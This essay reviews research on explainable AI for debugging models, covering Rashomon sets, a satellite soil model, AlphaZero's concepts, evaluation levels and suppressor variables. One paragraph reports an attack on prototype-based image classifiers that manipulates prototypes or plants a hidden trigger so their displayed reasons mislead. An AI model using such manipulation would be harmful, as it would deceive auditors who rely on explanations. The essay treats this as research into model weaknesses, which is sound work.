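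In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (2023), Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues in Biecek's group proposed Rashomon_DETECT, an algorithm for choosing which of many candidate models to compare. It starts with the best model and repeatedly adds the one that differs most, on average, from those already chosen. To compare two models, it plots a curve for each showing how the average prediction changes with a variable's value. The researchers' new measure of difference is the share of the variable's range over which one curve rises while the other falls. For example, it would register a difference if risk rose with age throughout in one Covid-19 model but fell between 20 and 40 in another. But it ignores steepness, so two models in which risk always rises with age would count as identical on age even if the risk rose ten times as fast in one.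 The researchers developed the method to predict the survival of patients with a rare and potentially fatal inflammatory syndrome, where doctors could check the competing curves against medical knowledge.

These methods have been easier to apply to small models than to large ones. *VAR* (2025) describes TimberTrek, a tool that lets users browse a whole Rashomon set of decision trees. Fisher and colleagues called calculating model class reliance for neural networks an open problem. The ranges may also be unreliable, since *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets were unstable.

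### A soil model for a satellite

Biecek's group, MI2.AI, questioned models in practice with partners including the European Space Agency. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) examines EAGLEEYES, a model that estimates the phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity of soil from hyperspectral aerial images. Such images record many narrow bands of wavelengths, in this case 150. EAGLEEYES had won a competition with 160 registered teams and inspired the model on board the satellite INTUITION-1.

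The basic version computes 1,200 features from each image and feeds them to four random forests, one for each soil property. The researchers compared its predictions with laboratory measurements. They then calculated SHAP values for the features and summed them by wavelength and by the type of calculation that produced each feature. Finally, they retrained the model on only the features that SHAP ranked most important.

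The model's main fault, revealed by the comparison with the measurements, was that about 90 per cent of its predictions fell within a narrow range. It therefore did badly on soils with unusually high or low values. According to the SHAP values, it relied on less than 1 per cent of its features. For phosphorus, even the most influential feature stopped affecting the predictions above a certain value, and the researchers suspected that the model used a minor feature to memorise individual outliers.

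Retraining with three features instead of 1,200 raised the average error only slightly:

| Soil property | Mean absolute error with 1,200 features | Mean absolute error with 3 features |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Magnesium | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Acidity (pH) | 0.206 | 0.213 |

In three other versions of the model, with up to 3,026 features, the error rose by at most 5 per cent.

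This result is useful for a satellite with little computing power, and it confirms that SHAP had picked out informative features. It is less impressive as debugging. An ordinary plot of predictions against measurements was enough to find the main fault. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the reliance on few features probably caused it, but the retraining doesn't settle this, because the other features may have had little to add. When they examined the worst predictions separately, the same features appeared in the overestimates, the underestimates and the best predictions, so they could not tell which features caused the errors. They don't report a version of the model that does better on unusual soils.

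The versions of EAGLEEYES also relied on different features, although their errors were almost the same size. Many features probably contain overlapping information, as *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> do in the small example. A ranking of features from one version would therefore be an unreliable guide to which wavelengths matter for soil in general.

### Learning from models in science

Scientists who use explanations to form hypotheses can test those hypotheses outside the model. Biecek and Samek's first example is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), by Felix Wong and colleagues. Wong's team tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. The team trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

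A chemist cannot see from a high score what makes a molecule promising, so the team searched the high-scoring molecules for smaller parts that could account for the score, and grouped compounds that shared such a part. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One group worked against bacteria that resist common antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

The explanation gave chemists a class of related molecules to vary and improve, which the scores could not. Wong said there was "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds attack bacterial membranes without substantially damaging human ones, according to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*. The compounds were still only candidates, and the researchers shared their findings with the non-profit Phare Bio for further analysis.

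The other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had still learned human concepts, such as king safety. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula that predicted it from the network's internal values, in most cases using 100,000 positions. If the formula also worked on new positions, the network held the information in an easily readable form. They repeated this for each layer and at many stages of training. Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The method finds correlations, so it cannot show that AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move.

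McGrath and colleagues also compared four training runs that started from different random numbers. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two favoured the second almost as strongly. The researchers took this as support for the view that neither reply is clearly better. A scientist who had studied only one network might well have concluded that AlphaZero had found the right move, even though another training run could have favoured the other reply. This makes a good case for combining two of Biecek and Samek's directions.

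McGrath's team mostly found knowledge in AlphaZero that humans already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to humans. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched its internal values for patterns that separated the two. They kept patterns that helped another AI system to learn and that seemed to be absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and afterwards they found AlphaZero's moves more often. Four players are a small sample, and Schut and colleagues admit that the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying. Still, the experiment goes further than the research Biecek and Samek cited in 2024, because people seem to have learned something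 new from the model.

### From RED XAI to "Model Science"

In *Model Science* (August 2025), Biecek and Samek expanded their programme into a proposal for a new discipline. They contrast it with data science, in which people typically start from one dataset, train many models and keep the best. A model scientist would start from one trained model and study it with many kinds of data, including artificial data. Their main reason for proposing the discipline is the spread of foundation models, whose training data are often no longer accessible.

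The discipline would have four pillars. Verification is checking whether the model works, explanation is finding out how it works, and control is making it work as it should, for instance by training it on human feedback or editing facts it has stored. Interface covers how people interact with the model and its explanations. The first three are in the order of a repair, since a developer has to notice a fault and understand it before correcting it, preferably without retraining the whole model.

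Under verification, Biecek and Samek point to popular models that did worse in use than standard tests had suggested. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, found that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper invented sentences in about 1 per cent of transcripts, and that 38 per cent of these inventions contained harmful or violent language. To describe how thoroughly someone has tested a model, Biecek and Samek define levels of evaluation:

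| Level | How people evaluate the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't | Someone uses a model for a new task without checking it |
| 1 | On the data used to train it | A statistician reports how well a linear model fits its own data |
| 2 | On separate but similar data | A developer splits a dataset at random into training and test data |
| 3 | On data that differ in a chosen respect | A bank's auditors test a credit model on a later period |
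| 4 | With adversarial cases, but little or no access to the model's internals | Testers misstate a car's mileage to get a cheaper insurance quote |
| 5 | With adversarial cases and full access to the internals | Attackers use the internal calculations of a publicly available language model |

They say that people rarely examine models at the higher levels. For example, the Covid-19 model with the hospital code would pass a level 2 test, because patients from the same hospitals would be in both halves of the data. A level 3 test in another region would reveal the fault without any explanation method, though an explanation could then help trace it to the code. The soil images for EAGLEEYES all date from 3 March 2021, so the competition's test data could not show how the model would do in another season.

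A model that passes a higher level does not necessarily pass the lower ones. Someone who attacks a model with full access to its internals may never test it on patients from another region, so the model could withstand a level 5 attack and still fail at level 3. A report that gives only the highest level reached could hide that failure.

*Model Science* keeps much of the 2024 paper. Biecek and Samek still want researchers to move from "justifying" predictions to "questioning" models, place red teaming under explanation, and repeat the husky example and other cases of spurious correlation. But they mention RED and BLUE only in passing, and now organise the field by what people do with a model rather than by who reads the explanation. They also say much less about comparing equally good models, remarking only that analysts sometimes compare several. This may be because few people can afford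 to train a foundation model several times.

The sequel differs most from the 2024 paper in its treatment of users. In 2024, Biecek and Samek complained about reviewers who demanded user studies, and warned against treating trust as the purpose of explanation. Under "interface", they now call user trust and understanding "central metrics" and describe user studies as a way to improve the tools. This only partly reverses their position, because they had objected to user studies as a general requirement, and the trust they now want is calibrated, meaning that users should rely on a model when it is right and be cautious when it may be wrong.

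Biecek and Samek have also moved some of their own RED work to this pillar. The 2024 paper illustrated what developers need with the figure of the football model, which came from research on interactive explanation by Biecek's group. The 2025 sequel places that research under "interface" and warns that several views at once can overwhelm people. It also cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in their models. The 2024 paper assumed that expert readers such as data scientists could handle complex explanations, so this finding strengthens the case for testing RED tools on developers.

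## How the paper was received and whether explanations find faults

### RED and BLUE in later frameworks

Two frameworks from 2025 cite Biecek and Samek and use their colour categories to match explanations to audiences. Francisco Herrera of the University of Granada co-wrote both, so they are weak evidence that the idea has spread widely.

Herrera and Calderón (2025) propose LoBOX, a scheme for governing AI systems that nobody can fully explain, in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*. An organisation first removes avoidable obscurity, such as poor documentation. It then contains what remains, for instance by restricting what a model may do on its own, and relies on audits and review boards to earn public trust. Developers and auditors get RED explanations, while lay users and decision makers get BLUE ones.

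Herrera and Calderón mix up the colours in one of their illustrations, perhaps by accident. A welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without giving a reason. After an audit, the agency adds specific reasons, references to the rules and a way to appeal. Herrera and Calderón call this RED XAI, but these changes help applicants contest a decision, so they are BLUE under both Biecek and Samek's scheme and LoBOX's own definition. The audit found unclear language and missing documentation, but nobody in the example looks for a fault in the model.

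Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, stay closer to the original. They repeat that RED XAI is relatively untapped and could make AI safer, but their framework explains individual predictions, and two of its three levels are for users. The first level produces an explanation faithful to the model, the second lets users help refine it, and the third uses a language model to put it into everyday words. They also divide BLUE into two shades according to the reader's expertise, which gives a place to the doctor, who fitted badly into the original table. Both frameworks use the colours mostly to match explanations to readers, and only a small part of each concerns finding faults.

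### Too few methods or too many

Two papers from 2026 give competing accounts of what is wrong with explainable AI. Neither cites Biecek and Samek's position paper, so they are not replies to it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers keep inventing methods before settling what the methods are for. They surveyed 617 papers, most of which proposed new methods, by having a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the papers formally defined what an explanation should achieve, although 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. User studies appeared in 11 per cent of the papers, which is further evidence that reviewers at these conferences do not generally insist on them.

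The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen wanted to debug and 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, so RED purposes were common. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Most used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. More people chose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not tested faithfulness at all or had assumed it.

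Even so, 26 of the 34 found the explanations at least moderately helpful, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Both points are fair, but they show only that the actual benefit is unknown, not that it is small. Srinivas recalls a similar lack of evidence at a 2023 workshop he co-organised on practical uses of explainable AI, which received surprisingly few papers about applications.

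Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree with Biecek and Samek about what should come first. Both groups want to judge an explanation by its purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want anyone to stop developing methods, and they largely exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding. Srinivas hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the contest used to measure progress in image recognition, much as Biecek and Samek hope for a Netflix Prize of debugging. On what should come first, Moshkovitz and colleagues have the better case, because a developer who already has 16 attribution techniques and no way to check them gains little from a seventeenth.

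Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the field more thoroughly but define it more narrowly. They follow a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in treating users' trust as the main aim of explanation and debugging as a secondary benefit. They find that explainable AI has failed at its main aim. Among other evidence, they cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased model advised them and explained its advice. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

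They also argue that explaining a black box with a second model is self-defeating. If the second model reproduces the first completely and faithfully, the first was never a black box. If it does not, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument fails for debugging. Suppose an explanation shows only that a tumour detector responds to the word "portable" on an x-ray. The explanation is very incomplete, but the developer can act on it without another one by covering the word and running the detector again.

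For developers, Afroogh and colleagues propose "Model-Centered Interpretability", which would use LIME, SHAP and other tools for debugging, optimisation and safety evaluation. This is close to RED XAI. The main difference is that Biecek and Samek want to learn about the world from models that predict well, whereas Afroogh and colleagues warn that these tools describe the model and do not explain phenomena outside it.

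### Searching for a planted fault

All these proposals for developers depend on whether explanations can show people faults they did not already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately giving image classifiers a fault. In one case, a network had to estimate bone age from x-rays of children's hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto every image in the pre-puberty class, and the network learned to rely on it. They also tested a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in place of the tag, and used knee x-rays and photographs of dogs.

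To confirm that a network had the fault, they took images it had put in other classes, added the tag, and counted how often it switched to the class that went with the tag. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent. Then they compared explanations from the faulty and sound networks. Some were attribution heat maps, some measured how much a prediction depended on a concept the user had defined in advance, and others ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction.

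When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it fairly well. The blur was harder to detect with heat maps or concepts, even for someone looking for it. An engineer who does not suspect the tag may inspect only images without it, and on those images none of the methods gave a clear warning. The heat maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the network ignored it.

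Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the rest nothing. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
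|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the participants who saw concepts did so with one. "Ineffective" is still slightly too strong a word for these results, because unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concepts rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while participants without explanations rated the two the same. The ranking of training images made people equally doubtful about both models, which doesn't help a developer tell which one is faulty.

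The students in the husky experiment probably did better because the snow was visible in the photographs. Faults may also be easier to spot with tables of data than with images. Every record in the hypothetical Covid-19 data would contain the hospital code, so an attribution could list it by name even if nobody suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models and caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data.

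Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain signs of a fault that people overlook. They used a classifier in place of a human reader. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced them, then tested it on the other 60 networks with new images.

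The idea comes from information theory. If *P* is the distribution of explanations from faulty networks and *Q* the distribution from sound ones, the lowest average loss a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}(P, Q)$$

where *D<sub>JS</sub>*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the distributions are. If they are identical, the divergence is 0 and the classifier can only guess. In practice the classifiers often fell short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues used their accuracy as the score, with 50 per cent as chance.

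Overall accuracy ranged from 57 to 100 per cent, depending on the images, the planted signal and the kind of explanation. On one of the two sets of images, the classifier identified faulty networks from heat maps at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the images did not contain the signal and belonged to classes the signal had never accompanied. The researchers could see nothing in those heat maps that would have alerted a person.

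This answers Adebayo and colleagues only in part. The classifier had learned from networks with the same planted signal, so somebody had to know the fault in advance and reproduce it a hundred times. A developer with one network and an unknown fault cannot do that. A better test would be to train the classifier on some faults and check whether it recognises a different one.

### Faults in working models

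Researchers know what the planted faults are, but these may not resemble faults that arise naturally. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Samek, looked for natural faults in models that learn from images without labels. Other developers build on these models and may inherit their faults. Using explanation methods designed for the purpose, the team found widespread Clever Hans effects. One model, for example, rated chest x-rays as similar because of text annotations on the images. In medical and industrial examples, systems built on such models performed markedly worse when conditions changed in plausible ways.

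This is better evidence for RED XAI than the husky example, since nobody had planted the faults. A test on data from the new conditions, which is level 3 in *Model Science*, could have revealed the drop in performance, but the explanations also pointed to a cause. The specialists who found these faults knew the Clever Hans effect well and were looking for it. An ordinary developer might have less success, and nobody knows how many faults the specialists missed.

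Explanations can also mislead because someone has tampered with the model. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked prototype-based classifiers, which many researchers regard as interpretable by design. Such a classifier compares parts of a new image with typical examples, called prototypes, and shows those prototypes as its reasons. They showed that an attacker can manipulate the prototypes or plant a hidden trigger, so that the displayed reasons give a false sense of security. This supports the position paper's reply to Rudin that interpretable models need questioning too. It does not count against her three-rule alternative to COMPAS, which has no neural network where an attacker could hide anything.

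### Suppressor variables

An attribution can also mislead when nobody has tampered with anything and it describes the model correctly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, demonstrate this with a model that has two features. The outcome *y* is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and

$$x_1 = y + h_1, \qquad x_2 = h_2$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are random noise with an average of zero. The second feature is pure noise and has no relation to *y*. But the two noises are correlated, so *x*<sub>2</sub> carries information about the noise in *x*<sub>1</sub>.

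Let the variances be 0.8 for *h*<sub>1</sub> and 0.5 for *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation 0.8. The best linear estimate of *h*<sub>1</sub> is then *h*<sub>2</sub> multiplied by

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8 / 0.5} \approx 1.01$$

The best linear model therefore subtracts 1.01*x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>1</sub>. This cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to about 0.29, and the share of wrong answers from about 13 to 3 per cent. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are about 0.70 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and −0.71 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the weight of the feature that is unrelated to the outcome is slightly larger in size.

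Statisticians call a feature like *x*<sub>2</sub> a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure usually depends on age, so a model may use age to detect unusual readings. An attribution would then mark age as important, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease. SHAP, LIME and Samek's layer-wise relevance propagation can all give suppressors a score. Common tests of faithfulness do not catch the problem, because they check whether removing a feature makes the predictions worse, and removing *x*<sub>2</sub> does make them worse.

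The weight of −0.71 does describe the model accurately, and a developer needs to know that the predictions will suffer if the sensor that measures *x*<sub>2</sub> breaks. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know which ones the model uses. But they argue that faithfulness alone cannot support a diagnosis, because the same weight may be a fault or a remedy, depending on how the data arose.

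In another of their examples, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* − *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *x*<sub>2</sub> again unrelated to *y*. The best model adds the two features and recovers *y* exactly. Suppose *y* is performance at work and *x*<sub>2</sub> encodes an applicant's sex. An attribution gives sex a high score, although the model's output is independent of sex. A developer who deleted *x*<sub>2</sub> to prevent discrimination would be left with *x*<sub>1</sub>, which does depend on sex, and so would introduce the bias she wanted to remove.

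This is a serious objection to Biecek and Samek's standard that RED explanations should be faithful to both model and data. The score for *x*<sub>2</sub> must be large to be faithful to the model but zero to be faithful to the data, so one number cannot satisfy both. The objection also applies to models simple enough to read, since readers can see the weight of −0.71 and can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

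Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. A technique called Pattern does this in this example by relating the model's output to each feature separately. The model subtracts 1.01*x*<sub>2</sub>, which leaves its output uncorrelated with *x*<sub>2</sub>, so Pattern gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues also want researchers to test methods on artificial data with known answers. Biecek and Samek accept such tests in controlled settings, although they object to the idea of a single "true explanation".

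However, the proposed requirement is too strict for some purposes. Suppose two independent genes are each present in half the population, and a disease strikes people who have exactly one of them. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, so a method that met the requirement would have to score both at zero, even though together they determine who falls ill. A developer may do better to keep the attribution and separately check how each important feature relates to the outcome, alone and in combination. This requires knowledge of the data, which people examining a finished model from outside often lack.
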